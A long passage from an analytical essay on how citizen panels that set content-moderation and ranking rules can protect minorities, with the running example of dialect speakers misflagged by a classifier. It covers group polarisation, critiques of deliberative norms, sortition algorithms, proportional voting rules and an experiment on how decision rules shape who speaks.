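Asch's finding about allies makes the seating plan important. If organisers seat the 100 members at random at ten tables of ten, on average about four tables will have no dialect speaker, four will have exactly one, and two will have more than one. About half of the eight dialect speakers will therefore have no ally at their table. Organisers could seat them in pairs at four tables, but the other six tables would hear from none of them.

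The order of speaking also matters. Suppose the first two people at a table want a penalty of 8. The third is unsure and assumes they know something, so she agrees. The fourth, who speaks the dialect, now faces three people who seem to have judged independently, though only two had formed a view. Sunstein calls this a cascade. People may join one because they trust the earlier speakers or because they don't want to seem difficult, and an observer usually cannot tell which.

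When members stay silent, the panel loses facts as well as opinions. Sunstein describes a hiring experiment in which each member of a three-person group received only part of the information about the candidates. Almost none of the groups chose the best candidate. Members tended to share good news about the candidate the group favoured and bad news about the others, and to keep the rest to themselves. On a citizen panel, a dialect speaker may be the only person who knows that a phrase the classifier marks as a threat is a greeting between friends. If she doesn't mention it, the others will vote without that information.

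### What counts as a reasonable contribution

Even members who do speak up may have little effect. Lynn Sanders argued in *Against Deliberation* (1997) that the word "deliberation" leads people to expect calm, reserved, selfless speech. In passages posted by Levine, who teaches civic studies, Sanders observes that some citizens are better than others at making their case sound rational, so they already appear to be deliberating. Sanders drew on jury studies in which women, non-white jurors and poorer jurors spoke less than others and rarely became foreman.

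In *Rethinking the Public Sphere*, the philosopher Nancy Fraser (1990) makes a related argument about the clubs and societies of early modern Europe. They claimed to let people debate as equals, but their rules of style and decorum were themselves signs of rank. Fraser argues that asking people to behave "as if" they were equal usually helps those who already have an advantage, because it makes the inequality harder to mention. She would rather discuss the inequality openly. In the dialect case, a panel member might speak heatedly, in the dialect, about what it is like to lose half her readers. The other members may mistake this for aggression, as the classifier does, and might conclude that the classifier is right.

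Iris Marion Young explained in *Social Difference as a Political Resource* that many supporters of deliberation want citizens to set aside their particular loyalties and look for what they have in common. Young objected to this expectation. A facilitator might innocently ask everyone to think about "users in general". The 92 lose nothing by doing so, since the classifier works fairly well in their language, but the eight would have to give up their main argument. Young proposed adding greeting, rhetoric and storytelling to critical argument. The Evergreen State College course page *Elements of communicative democracy* describes these as ways of speaking across difference when people share little understanding.

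Young's remedy has a drawback, because the majority can tell stories too. A member who has received death threats can tell a story at least as moving as the one about lost readers, and nine or ten other members may have similar stories. A norm of giving reasons sometimes protects the weaker side. Under that norm, "I don't like the way they talk" is not a sufficient reason, and the dialect speakers can point to the gap between 5% and 20%, which is a fact no matter who cites it.

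Young also raised a problem that more courteous discussion would not solve. Robertson (2001), in *Why Can't We Have It All?*, summarised it as cultural hegemony, which can inhibit democratic decisions even where everyone is genuinely included. Some of the eight may have learned at school that their dialect is coarse, and may vote for the penalty themselves. This is difficult to test, because if dialect speakers object to the penalty, that shows it harms them, and if they support it, a critic can say they have absorbed the majority's values. A panel that overruled its members on those grounds would treat them with some contempt.

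All three critics are mainly concerned with social advantage rather than numbers. Ten lawyers could dominate a panel of 100 despite being a minority. In the dialect case, the speakers face both problems if we assume that they are poorer than average as well as few.

### Losing once and losing every time

Suppose the panel raises the penalty to 8. Under the definition used so far, that one decision could be majority capture, because it may take away much of a small group's voice on the platform. Tyranny means that the majority rules the minority, which is a broader and worse charge than making one bad decision.

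People accept defeat in a fair vote partly because they may win the next one. The winners have a reason to be moderate, since they may need the losers' support later. Both reasons depend on majorities changing from question to question. If a member has a 40% chance of losing each vote, and the votes are independent, her chance of losing ten in a row is about 1 in 9,500. When the same eight people lose all ten votes, bad luck is a less likely explanation than a single division that runs through every question, whether the panel is discussing hostile posts, local news or which creators to promote.

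Political theorists call a group that loses vote after vote a persistent minority. Its members have the same voting rights as everyone else, but the panel could discard their ballots without changing any result, so nobody needs to bargain with them. This gives them a complaint against the majority's authority that someone who loses a single vote does not have, however bad the decision.

A group's persistent losses prove tyranny only if the group is also losing on interests that matter. People who want violent videos at the top of everyone's feed, for example, might lose every vote and deserve to lose. This condition brings back Lafont's point about stakes and the argument over which interests count as weighty.

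A pattern of defeats cannot be seen in a jury that meets once to answer one question. If the operator convenes a new jury for each setting, the dialect speakers might lose every time without any jury having treated them as a permanent minority. A standing body such as Aytac's citizen board would at least have a voting record to examine.

### Balanced materials and facilitators

Organisers can try to correct the argument pool by supplying the missing arguments. Sunstein thinks this probably explains why Fishkin's Deliberative Polls, which use briefing materials meant to be balanced, do not polarise consistently. At a British poll on crime, the share of participants who thought sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to prevent crime fell from 57% to 38%. In American polls, support for more legal pressure on fathers to pay child support grew from 70% to 85%, which is consistent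 with polarisation, but support for making divorce harder rose from a minority of 36% to a majority of 57%. The polls did not isolate the effect of the briefing materials, so Sunstein's explanation is only a plausible guess.

People given balanced information may use it to support what they already believe. *The impact of cognitive bias on deliberation*, a page by Involve, a British organisation that promotes public participation, describes a well-known study in which people with strong views on the death penalty did this with research on whether it deters crime. The page also gives a more encouraging example. In 2010, about 3,000 Americans in 19 communities spent a day discussing how to balance the federal budget. Conservatives became more willing to tax the very wealthy, and liberals became more willing to accept a 5% cut across many programmes. The evaluators partly credited the shared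 goal of reducing the deficit. But the organisers had chosen that goal, and someone who thought the deficit unimportant would not have found the discussion especially balanced.

Somebody also has to decide which arguments belong in the briefing. Sunstein replies that we can often tell which views are reasonable without knowing which is right. That seems true of familiar disputes, where each side has spokespeople, but it is less reassuring when the organisers have never heard of the problem. If nobody on the staff speaks a minority dialect, the briefing may discuss free speech and safety at length without mentioning the classifier's error rates on that dialect.

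A facilitator can give everyone a turn and ask for written opinions before anyone talks. Written opinions would help with both cascades and fear of embarrassment, but a facilitator cannot make the other panelists believe what they hear.

### Letting the minority meet first

Some theorists would let the minority meet alone before the whole panel meets. Jane Mansbridge proposes that people move back and forth between a protected group, where they can work out what they think, and a wider, less friendly one, where they test it. Fraser calls the larger social equivalent a "subaltern counterpublic", meaning a place where members of a subordinate group develop their own account of their needs. American feminists used journals, bookshops and conferences in this way, and developed terms such as "sexual harassment" and "date rape", which made it much easier to complain about those experiences in public.

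The eight dialect speakers might similarly find that they all lost readers in the same month, collect examples of misread posts, and agree on what to ask for. At the joint meeting, each would know that the other seven would back her up. Sunstein accepts much of this argument, because low-status members are often quiet in mixed groups. In *Talking with like-minded people*, a Finnish experiment, participants with fewer resources felt more equal in like-minded groups than in mixed ones.

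One objection is that these separate groups, which theorists call enclaves, are just where Sunstein expects polarisation. The eight might enter their meeting wanting a penalty of 2 and leave it wanting 0, convinced that anyone who disagrees is prejudiced. Karpowitz, Raphael and Hammond (2009) reply in *Deliberative democracy and inequality* that enclaves vary. Some consist of people who already share an opinion, and others of people who share an identity that matters to them or a position in society, such as creators whose income depends on dialect posts. People in the same social position may still disagree about what to do, so their arguments need not all support the same conclusion.

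Karpowitz and colleagues tested the idea in California in 2006. Twelve people from groups with little access to fast internet, including disabled, elderly and low-income residents, spent three weekends considering whether local governments should build broadband networks. They read a briefing paper, questioned eleven experts, and agreed on ten pages of recommendations. They reported more disagreement over time, and by the end all twelve could name an important difference of opinion within the group. Some wanted free service for poor households, while others feared that a free service would be inferior. They settled on a "free or discounted" service with the same speed and privacy as the full-price one.

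This is good evidence that an enclave can avoid polarisation, but not that enclaves generally do, because it comes from twelve people discussing a fairly new issue with a facilitator and a good deal of outside information. Hammond also directed one of the two university centres that organised the event. The twelve never had to join a larger panel and win a vote, as the dialect speakers would.

Separate meetings also require organisers to decide which groups get one. Dialect speakers have a strong claim, but so do people who receive constant abuse, and if both meet separately, the joint session may begin with two groups already fixed in their positions. Fraser admits that counterpublics can exclude people too. The eight may include a popular comedian and a retired teacher who thinks the teasing has gone too far, and the teacher could be outnumbered even within that group.

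### Rights and vetoes

A right outside the panel's control would protect the minority even if it lost every argument. For instance, the rules might bar any penalty if the classifier wrongly marks harmless posts in one dialect at more than twice the rate of those in another. The current penalty would fail that test, since the error rates are 20% and 5%. Aytac's proposal for court review of discrimination is a looser version of the same idea.

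Someone must still write the right and interpret it. If a majority writes it, the same people can get their way at that stage instead, though they may be more generous when they don't yet know which cases will arise. Rights can also conflict. People who receive abuse can claim a right to safety, and suspending the penalty would expose them to more abuse. More detailed rights also leave the panel less to decide. A limit on unequal error rates leaves it plenty of choices, but a guarantee that no group ever loses reach would leave it almost none.

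A veto is simpler, because it lets the group judge when its interests are at stake. But like a unanimity rule on Aytac's board, it can entrench the status quo. The penalty is 6 now. Suppose that after discussion most of the 92 want 8, while the eight still want 2. The eight can veto any increase, but the majority will vote down any decrease, so the penalty stays at 6, which neither side wants.

The result changes if the penalty lapses to 0 unless the panel renews it. Suppose the eight dislike a setting more the further it is from 2. They would accept anything up to 4, because 4 is no further from 2 than 0 is. The majority would probably propose 4, the highest figure it could get. The same veto therefore leaves the minority with 6 under one default and 4 under the other, so whoever writes the default has as much influence as whoever holds the veto. But if talks break down, an expiring penalty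 leaves people who receive abuse with no protection, and they may be a vulnerable minority as well.

### Predictions that data could refute

Each of these arguments has observable implications. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues distinguish three easily confused patterns: opinions in a group becoming more alike, the group's average opinion moving towards the nearer extreme, and the average moving towards the views of advantaged members. A panel could show any one of these without the others.

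| Argument | What we should see if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Outvoting | Opinions on the first day predict the final vote | Initial minorities often win |
| Lopsided arguments | Tables move further the way they leaned, and less so when they receive the missing arguments | New opposing arguments make no difference |
| Social comparison | People shift after seeing others' positions, even without discussion | Positions alone have no effect |
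| Silence | Minority members speak more when they have an ally, and vote differently in secret | Allies and secret ballots change nothing |
| Norms of speech | Listeners discount the same point when a lower-status member makes it, and groups move towards the views of advantaged members | Listeners weigh the point equally whoever makes it |
| Persistent minority | The same people lose across many unrelated questions | Winners and losers change from vote to vote |
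| Separate meetings | Members who met alone first speak more and persuade others more at the joint session | They return more extreme and persuade nobody |

A null result would be more informative for some of these arguments than for others. If secret and open votes match, members are probably not hiding their opinions, but they may still have kept useful facts to themselves. The effects of numbers and status are especially hard to separate, because on most panels the larger group is also the more advantaged one. The best test would be a panel with a disadvantaged majority. If the panel's opinion still moved towards the views of the advantaged minority, Sanders, Young and Fraser would have identified a problem that giving disadvantaged groups more seats cannot fix.

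## The mathematics of choosing members and counting votes

Before a panel meets, organisers can calculate how often a lottery will leave a group out, or which post will come first under a given voting rule. These calculations don't show whether members will vote honestly or how much protection a minority deserves. But every panel needs some lottery and some way of counting votes, and the choice of either can decide the result, even when it looks technical.

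### How often a lottery misses a small group

Suppose organisers could draw members directly from a population in which 4% of people belong to the religious minority. Each person drawn has a 0.96 probability of being outside the minority, so a panel of *n* people includes none of its members with probability $0.96^n$. For Aytac's board of 51, this probability is about 12.5%, and the minority gets fewer than its two seats in 39% of such boards. Organisers would need a panel of 113 to bring the chance of including no minority members below 1%.

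Splitting the panel into small groups makes this worse. About 66% of ten-person tables drawn in the same way would have no member of the minority, so most people would discuss threatening posts without anyone at their table who receives them.

Combinations of traits are even harder to represent. *New publication*, by Spada and a co-author, gives the example of a population with five equal groups for each of ethnicity, age, income and region, and two for gender. That makes 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 2 = 1,250 combinations, so a panel would need 1,250 people to include one of each. According to the paper, most mini-publics have around 70 members or fewer.

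A larger panel makes it less likely that random selection will leave a minority underrepresented, but the majority can still outvote that minority. *The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (2025) follows Fishkin in judging a panel by how closely its decision matches the one the whole population would reach if everybody deliberated. By that standard, a panel that votes down the minority's signal against threatening posts has performed well if the population would also have voted it down after deliberating.

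### Quotas and unequal chances

Most people decline the invitation. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) gives typical response rates of 2% to 5%, although Spada and his co-author report 23% for a British assembly on Brexit in 2017. The volunteers usually include too many graduates.

In its simplest form, stratified selection divides the pool into groups and holds a separate lottery in each. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) gives the example of a panel of 25 with six seats for people aged 18 to 29, eight for ages 30 to 44, seven for ages 45 to 64, and four for anyone older. Most panels have to match the population on several traits at once, so organisers set quotas, such as between 19 and 21 women on a panel of 40, and use a computer to search for a panel that meets all of them. A quota for religion would guarantee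 the minority its two seats out of 51.

Quotas give volunteers unequal chances of selection. Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia (2023), in *Mini-Public Selection*, describe a panel of 100 on climate change in a country where 18% of people are "not very concerned" about it. The quota for that view is 16 to 20 seats, but only 5% of the 1,000 volunteers hold it, so a simple lottery would seat about five of them. If the organisers seat 18, each of the 50 volunteers who hold that view has a 36% chance, while each of the other 950 has an 8.6% chance.

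This is less unfair to the 950 than it looks, because unconcerned people were much less likely to volunteer. Across volunteering and selection together, the average person in each group has the same chance of ending up on the panel. But the quota cannot ensure that the 50 unconcerned volunteers think like the many unconcerned people who didn't volunteer.

### Making the chances as equal as possible

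An enormous number of possible panels usually satisfy the quotas, and each volunteer's chance of selection depends on how the computer chooses among those panels. Suppose, for example, that a panel of two must have one man and one woman, and one person under 40 and one over. The volunteers are two younger women, two older men, three older women and one younger man. A valid panel pairs either a younger woman with an older man, or an older woman with the younger man.

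Equal chances of 25% each are impossible here. The younger man has to serve whenever any of the three older women does, so his chance equals the sum of theirs. Organisers can still choose how to distribute the inequality.

| Aim of the lottery | Each older woman | Each younger woman or older man | The younger man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the lowest chance (LEXIMIN) | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Lower the highest chance (Minimax) | 11% | 33% | 33% |
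| Balance the two (Goldilocks) | 14% | 28% | 43% |
| Make every valid panel equally likely (MaxEntropy) | 14% | 29% | 43% |

Flanigan and colleagues developed LEXIMIN, an algorithm that makes the lowest chance of selection in the pool as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. A real pool has far too many valid panels to list, so the algorithm starts with a few and finds the fairest lottery among them. It then adds whichever new panel would improve that lottery most, and repeats until no addition helps.

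The researchers compared LEXIMIN with LEGACY, a program the Sortition Foundation in Britain had used before. LEGACY picked members one at a time, avoiding anyone whose selection seemed likely to break a quota later. In nine of the ten real panels studied, it gave some volunteers almost no chance of selection. They tended to have several over-represented traits. In one pool, 1,727 people competed for 110 seats, so an equal chance would have been 6.4%. The volunteer least likely to be chosen had at most a 0.03% chance under LEGACY, while LEXIMIN gave everyone at least 2.6%. On the median panel, LEGACY gave 46% of the pool a lower chance than LEXIMIN gave anyone.

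People can improve their chance of selection under LEXIMIN by lying about themselves. If one of the older men in the example claims to be under 40, his chance rises from 20% to 30%. Under Minimax it stays at 33%. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, explain that in a real pool someone who guesses which traits are scarce can raise their chance under LEXIMIN to certainty. An organised group could use this to capture seats meant for others. Minimax removes most of the incentive to lie, but it often leaves many honest volunteers with no chance of selection.

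Baharav and Flanigan proposed Goldilocks as a compromise. It looks for the lottery that minimises

$$\frac{\text{highest chance}}{\text{average chance}} + \frac{\text{average chance}}{\text{lowest chance}}$$

The first term grows when somebody is nearly certain of a seat, and the second grows when somebody is nearly excluded. On data from real assemblies, Goldilocks came close to both LEXIMIN's lowest chance and Minimax's highest chance at once. This is not guaranteed, and in the example above Goldilocks falls well short of both.

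All of these programs except LEGACY build their lottery from a small set of panels, which can hurt a group that has no quota. De Azevedo and Gölz tested this on real lotteries by removing the quota for one trait, such as age, and checking how often the selected panel would still have met it. For many traits, the LEXIMIN and Goldilocks lotteries had no chance of meeting the removed quota, because no panel in the small set met it. The dialect speakers would be in this position if the organisers set no quota for dialect.

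MaxEntropy, the algorithm de Azevedo and Gölz designed, was more likely to meet the missing quota. It has the same effect as drawing names at random, discarding the panel if it breaks a quota, and repeating until one passes, but it uses a shortcut because actually doing this would take far too long. Its panels also contained more varied combinations of traits. But the volunteers least likely to be chosen had an average chance of 3.4% across 47 lotteries, compared with 8% under LEXIMIN. MaxEntropy also failed to find a panel within 20 minutes for eight of the 86 lotteries the researchers tried it on.

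Hardly anyone outside the field could check these programs, so volunteers have to trust the organisers. Volunteers have some reason to be wary, because in 2017 and 2018 an employee recruiting for the Irish Citizens' Assembly signed up seven people through personal connections. Flanigan and colleagues helped make one selection in Michigan easier to check by turning LEXIMIN's result into a list of 1,000 numbered panels. Each volunteer could see how many of the panels they were on, and lottery machines drew the three digits of the winning panel's number live.

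### Giving a minority extra seats

Even a fair lottery leaves the religious minority with two of the 51 seats. Organisers can go further by oversampling, which can mean two different things. One is sending more invitations to a group that seldom replies, to help it reach its proportional share, and the OECD accepts that this may be desirable. The other is reserving additional seats for a group, which gives it more than its share. FIDE's *Including the underrepresented*, a guide from a European organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, reports that the United Kingdom's climate assembly reserved additional seats for people from Northern Ireland.

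Suppose Aytac's board reserves eight seats for the minority instead of two. If members sit at random tables of ten, the chance that a given table has nobody from the minority falls from 64% to 15%. The effect on votes is much smaller, as the minority would still need 18 allies for a simple majority, down from 24. The other 96% of the population would have 43 seats rather than 49. The board could preserve their share of the vote by counting each minority member's vote as a quarter. All eight could still speak and share what they know, though they might reasonably feel insulted.

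*Local Evidence and Diversity in Minipublics* (Bardhi and Bobkova, 2022) models a policymaker who picks citizens, each of whom can look for evidence about a policy's effect on people like themselves. In the model, the best panel over-represents groups at the margins of the population and under-represents those near the middle. This is a reason to give marginal groups extra seats even when protecting them is not the aim. But the model is about what the policymaker learns, so it gives no reason to expect that these groups will win more votes.

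A minority with two seats can also easily lose one. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) notes that members often drop out on or around the first day. If each member has a 10% chance of leaving, there is a 19% chance that the minority will lose at least one of its two seats. The paper proposes choosing a panel that should still be representative after some members leave, instead of relying on replacements.

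A board that replaces a third of its members each year also has difficulty representing a 4% minority. Each intake has 17 seats, and 4% of 17 is only 0.68 of a seat, too little to entitle the minority to a seat every year. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) distinguishes between representing groups on every panel in a series, in the running total after each panel, and only in the final total. If the running total had to be proportional, the minority could expect one seat by the second year and two by the third. It could wait much longer if only the final total had to be proportional.

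### Setting a single number

Suppose a panel of 50 must set the reliability weight for the three hospital posts, with the rest of the weight going to engagement. Thirty members want 0.2 and twenty want 0.6. The panel could adopt the median, which is the middle answer when all 50 are in order, or the mean, which is the sum of the answers divided by 50.

| Rule | What the twenty ask for | Resulting reliability weight | Order of posts |
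|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.6 | 0.20 | A, C, B |
| Median | 1.0 | 0.20 | A, C, B |
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.36 | A, B, C |
| Mean | 1.0 | 0.52 | B, C, A |

Under the mean, the twenty can put the careful report, post B, on top if six of them exaggerate. The report ranks above the rumour when the reliability weight passes 0.4, and six members asking for 1.0 instead of 0.6 raise the mean to 0.408.

Using the median removes the incentive to exaggerate. If the median is 0.2, a member who wants 0.6 is already above it, so asking for 1.0 doesn't change it. She could move it only by asking for less than 0.2, and that would move it further from 0.6. Answering honestly is therefore her best strategy, as long as she always prefers a weight closer to the one she wants.

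But the median is robust to exaggeration because it does not reflect how far away the minority is. The twenty could want 0.21 or 1.0, for good reasons or bad, and the panel would still set 0.2. The median can also jump when opinion falls into two camps. If the public divides 60 to 40, a random panel of 51 will have a majority from the smaller camp about 7% of the time, and the weight will then be 0.6 instead of 0.2. The mean is much steadier, because it moves by only 0.008 when one member of the panel of 50 switches camps.

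The mean gives the minority some influence, at least while people are honest. Once the thirty notice what the twenty are doing, they can ask for 0. If the twenty ask for 1.0, the mean is 0.4, which is the share of members in the smaller camp. It no longer contains any information about what weight people want, and in this example it leaves posts A and B tied. Organisers could limit exaggeration by accepting only answers within a set range, but that would make organiser capture easier.

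Real formulas have many weights, which causes a further problem for the median. Suppose a panel must divide a total weight of 1 among engagement, reliability and local news. A third of the members want to give all of it to engagement, a third to reliability and a third to local news. Two thirds of members therefore give each value 0, so all three medians are 0 and the feed has no formula. The mean gives each value a third. Bachmann and colleagues suggest treating decisions in AI development as known problems in social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. This one is a portioning problem, in which a group divides a fixed total among several uses.

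A panel could instead vote on changes to the existing weight and require a supermajority. With a two-thirds rule, the panel of 50 needs 34 votes, which neither camp has. If the weight is between 0.2 and 0.6, the thirty will vote against raising it and the twenty against lowering it, so it will not change. That range includes weights that put the rumour first and weights that put the careful report first, so the operator's original setting decides which post users see at the top.

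A supermajority rule, such as the 70% threshold in Ovadya's assembly, protects only fairly large minorities unless it requires near-unanimity. If a panel of *n* members needs *t* votes to pass a proposal, *n* − *t* + 1 members can block it. Four members out of 100 could therefore block a proposal only if the rule required at least 97 votes.

### Sharing out several places

A minority has better prospects when the panel makes several choices together. Suppose the 50 members must pick five new signals for the ranking formula. Thirty members approve only of $a_1$ to $a_5$, which favour lively posts, and the other twenty approve only of $b_1$ to $b_5$, which favour reliable ones. If the panel takes the five signals with the most approvals, the majority fills every place, because each *a* has thirty approvals and each *b* has twenty. Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014) point out in *Justified Representation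 in Approval-Based Committee Voting* that the same would happen with a split of 51% to 49%.

They proposed a minimum standard called justified representation. Suppose *n* members fill *k* places, member *i* approves the set of items $A_i$, and the panel chooses the set *W*. Then *W* provides justified representation if there is no group of members $N^*$ for which all three of these are true:

$$|N^*| \ge \frac{n}{k}, \qquad \bigcap_{i \in N^*} A_i \ne \varnothing, \qquad A_i \cap W = \varnothing \ \text{ for every } i \in N^*$$

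In words, if a group is large enough to deserve a place and its members all approve of at least one item in common, at least one of them must approve of something chosen. Here *n*/*k* is 10, so the twenty must get at least one *b*. The panel can guarantee this by picking the most approved item, setting aside everyone who approves of it, and repeating with those who remain. It would choose an *a*, set aside the thirty, and then choose a *b*.

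One place out of five is still low for 40% of the panel. Stronger rules are based on the idea that a group with at least $\ell n/k$ members who agree on at least $\ell$ items deserves $\ell$ places. The twenty qualify for two. Under extended justified representation, which Aziz and colleagues also introduced, at least one member of such a group must approve of $\ell$ chosen items. *Proportional Justified Representation* (Sánchez-Fernández, Elkind and colleagues, 2016) proposes a rule of the same name, which requires only that the members between them approve of $\ell$ chosen items. In this example, both rules require two *b*'s for the twenty and three *a*'s for the thirty.

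The two rules can give different results when opinions overlap. Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues give an example in which eight people choose four items. Items $c_1$ to $c_4$ have two supporters each, and choosing them gives everyone exactly one item they like. Four of the eight people also share two other favourites, $c_5$ and $c_6$. Because this group is half the voters, it deserves two places. Choosing $c_1$ to $c_4$ fails the extended rule because nobody in the group gets two items they like. It passes the proportional rule because the group's members between them approve of all four chosen items. People could reasonably disagree about which rule is fairer.

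Proportional approval voting, which the Danish mathematician Thorvald Thiele devised in the nineteenth century, satisfies both rules. Each member contributes 1 point for the first chosen item they approve of, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on, and the panel picks the set with the most points. Five *a*'s score 30 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) = 68.5. The panel chooses three *a*'s and two *b*'s, which score 85, compared with 82.5 for four *a*'s and one *b* and about 81.7 for two *a*'s and three *b*'s. Finding the best set can take a computer a very long time when there are many items. A faster version, which Sweden briefly used in the early 1900s, fills one place at a time, but Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues proved that it can violate even basic justified representation when there are six or more places.

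Proportional rules give the majority less of what it wants. Five *a*'s would receive 150 approvals in total, while three *a*'s and two *b*'s receive 130. The rules also apply regardless of what the items are. Ten members who agreed on a signal that promoted harassment would be as entitled to a place on the list as ten who wanted reliable health news, so the panel would still need rights or some other filter to keep harmful items off.

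The greatest limitation for small groups is the threshold *n*/*k*. A group of four on a panel of 100 deserves a place only when there are at least 25 places to fill, and the eight dialect speakers only when there are at least 13. When the panel sets one number, *k* is 1 and the threshold is the entire panel. Organisers can lower the threshold by putting many decisions into one vote, but the penalty for hostile posts is a single setting for everyone, so the panel can't give the dialect speakers a share of it.

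### Counting support group by group

Another approach is to ask how much support a proposal has within each group, and to favour those with support in all of them. Polis, a program for large online consultations, does this. Participants agree or disagree with one another's short statements, and the software sorts them into groups according to how they voted. It then gives each statement *s* a score called group-informed consensus:

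$$\text{score}(s) = \prod_{g} \frac{1 + \text{number in group } g \text{ who agree with } s}{2 + \text{number in group } g \text{ who voted on } s}$$

Each fraction is roughly the share of the group that agrees, and the formula multiplies the fractions together. The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, explains that the added 1 and 2 give a group a value of one half before anyone in it votes, and keep the first few votes from having too much effect.

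Suppose a panel of 100 divides into a group of 80 and a group of 20, and everyone votes on two proposals. The table uses the plain shares, without the added 1 and 2.

| Proposal | Support among the 80 | Support among the 20 | Support overall | Product | Lowest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Y | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.42 | 0.65 |

X wins on total votes, but Y wins easily on the product. With the additions, the scores become 0.20 for X and 0.41 for Y, so Y still wins. Choosing Y means adopting a proposal with 11 fewer supporters. The product also gives each member of the smaller group more influence, because one extra vote raises support by 5 percentage points in the group of 20 but by only 1.25 in the group of 80.

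A maximin rule goes further and ranks proposals only by their lowest share. Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, who apply justified representation to online comments, define the maximin score of item *i* as

$$\min_{g} \frac{\text{number in group } g \text{ who approve of } i}{\text{size of group } g}$$

Maximin also ranks Y above X, but it can sacrifice much more total support than the product does. Suppose one proposal has 95% support among the 80 and 40% among the 20, while another has 45% in both groups. The first has the higher product, 0.38 to 0.20. Maximin ranks the second higher because 45% is more than 40%, so one extra supporter among the 20 outweighs 40 fewer among the 80. In total, 84 members support the first proposal and only 45 support the second.

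Both rules are better at blocking proposals than at passing them. If all of the 20 favour a protective signal but only 30% of the 80 do, its product and its lowest share are both 0.30, so it will lose to almost anything with moderate support on both sides. Revel and colleagues similarly worry that ranking comments this way may let moderate comments crowd out views that matter a great deal to one group. Justified representation would give the 20 a place for their signal if the panel had at least five places to fill.

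The result also depends on how the software or the organisers draw the groups. Suppose the four members of the religious minority vote like the majority on most questions, so Polis puts them in the group of 80. The other 96 members all support a proposal to stop removing threats against the minority, and none of the four do. Support is then 95% in the group of 80 and 100% in the other group, and the product is 0.95, which looks like near-unanimous support. If the organisers had made the minority a separate group in advance, the same votes would have given shares of 100% and 0%, and a product of 0.

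## Experiments that vary who is in the group and how it decides

Calculations about voting rules treat members' opinions as fixed, but a rule can also change what people say before they vote. A majority that needs only 51 of 100 votes can ignore the eight dialect speakers once it has those votes, but it has to win over all eight if the panel must be unanimous. Experiments can test whether people behave differently under the two rules.

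In a randomised experiment, researchers use chance to decide who sits together or which rule a group follows. With enough groups, the people in each condition will be alike on average, so any large difference in the results probably comes from what the researchers varied. Records of real assemblies rarely allow this inference, because organisers choose the members and rules for reasons that may also affect the outcome. But most of the experimental groups described here were small, met for a day or less, and made no decision that bound anyone outside the group.

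### How the voting rule changes who speaks

Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, put 470 Americans into 94 groups of five. They randomly assigned how many women each group had, from none to five, and whether it would decide by majority or unanimously. Each group had to choose the "most just" way to share money that its members would later earn by correcting spelling mistakes. Members could keep their own earnings, guarantee everyone a minimum, or split the total equally. The groups talked for about 25 minutes on average, without a moderator, and voted by secret ballot. The researchers recorded each person on a separate audio track and measured how long they spoke.

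The table shows the average share of the conversation for each woman and each man in the mixed groups. An equal share would be 20%.

| Women in the group | Majority rule: each woman | Majority rule: each man | Unanimity: each woman | Unanimity: each man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 20.4% | 18.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

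Unanimity helps women speak more equally when they are few in a group, and majority rule does so when they are many. Under majority rule, a lone woman spoke much less than the men around her, and women reached equality only when there were four of them. Under unanimity, a lone woman came close to an equal share of the talk, but a lone man among four women spoke far more than his share. Across the mixed groups, each additional woman narrowed the gap between men and women by about 4 percentage points under majority rule and widened it by about 3 under unanimity.

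Karpowitz and his co-authors argue that this happens because a group that must be unanimous needs its lone member's vote, so the others have a reason to draw that person out. Lone men and lone women both gain, but a woman rises from a very low share to a nearly equal one, while a man rises from a nearly equal share to a dominant one.

A panel with a disadvantaged majority would help separate the effects of numbers and status, and the groups of four women and one man are a small version of one. Both effects seem to matter, because the man had no advantage when the women could outvote him, but when the group needed his vote he spoke much more than a lone woman did in the same position.

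Speaking time also affected how people saw one another. After the discussion, each member privately named the most influential person in the group. When women were in the minority, a woman came first or tied for first in 25% of the unanimous groups and 13% of the majority-rule groups. No lone woman did so under majority rule. When women were in the majority, the figures were 53% under unanimity and 73% under majority rule. Karpowitz and colleagues estimate that speaking time accounts for 59% of the effect on influence. That estimate is less certain than the other figures because they randomised the decision rule and the number of women, but not how much anyone talked.

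The pattern of women speaking less remained after the researchers accounted for whether each person agreed with the group's initial majority. They checked this because women might have spoken less only because someone else had already made their point.

Some of the individual comparisons are weak, so the trend across all the groups is better evidence than any single comparison. Each combination of decision rule and gender mix had only six to ten groups, and the researchers used one-tailed tests, which check for a difference only in the predicted direction and so find one more easily. In groups with two women, the gap was 5.6 points under majority rule and 4.0 under unanimity. Only the first gap is statistically significant, but the two are hardly different from each other. The groups with three women under majority rule did not fit the theory, since the women had most of the votes and still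 spoke much less than the men. The researchers suggest that women may need more than a bare majority, or that this result was due to chance.

All the participants were white and non-Hispanic, so the experiment did not test whether unanimity would do as much for a religious or linguistic minority. Even if it would, a panel contains many minorities at once. Karpowitz and his co-authors advise organisers to use unanimity when men outnumber women and majority rule when women are a large majority. But on a panel of 100 that includes eight dialect speakers and ten lawyers, both groups are minorities. Unanimity might give the dialect speakers a fair hearing but give the lawyers far more influence than is fair. It would also let any one member block a change.

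One possible compromise is to require unanimity only at the small tables, for example on the list of concerns each table reports, and let the whole panel vote by majority. The experiment gives some reason to expect that this would encourage quiet members to speak, but it did not test a group that used different rules for discussion and for the final decision.

Women in all-female groups spoke for longer than women in mixed groups with a female majority, while men did not benefit significantly from all-male groups. This modestly supports letting a minority meet alone first. But none of these women then had to persuade a mixed group of their conclusions, which is the harder part of that proposal.

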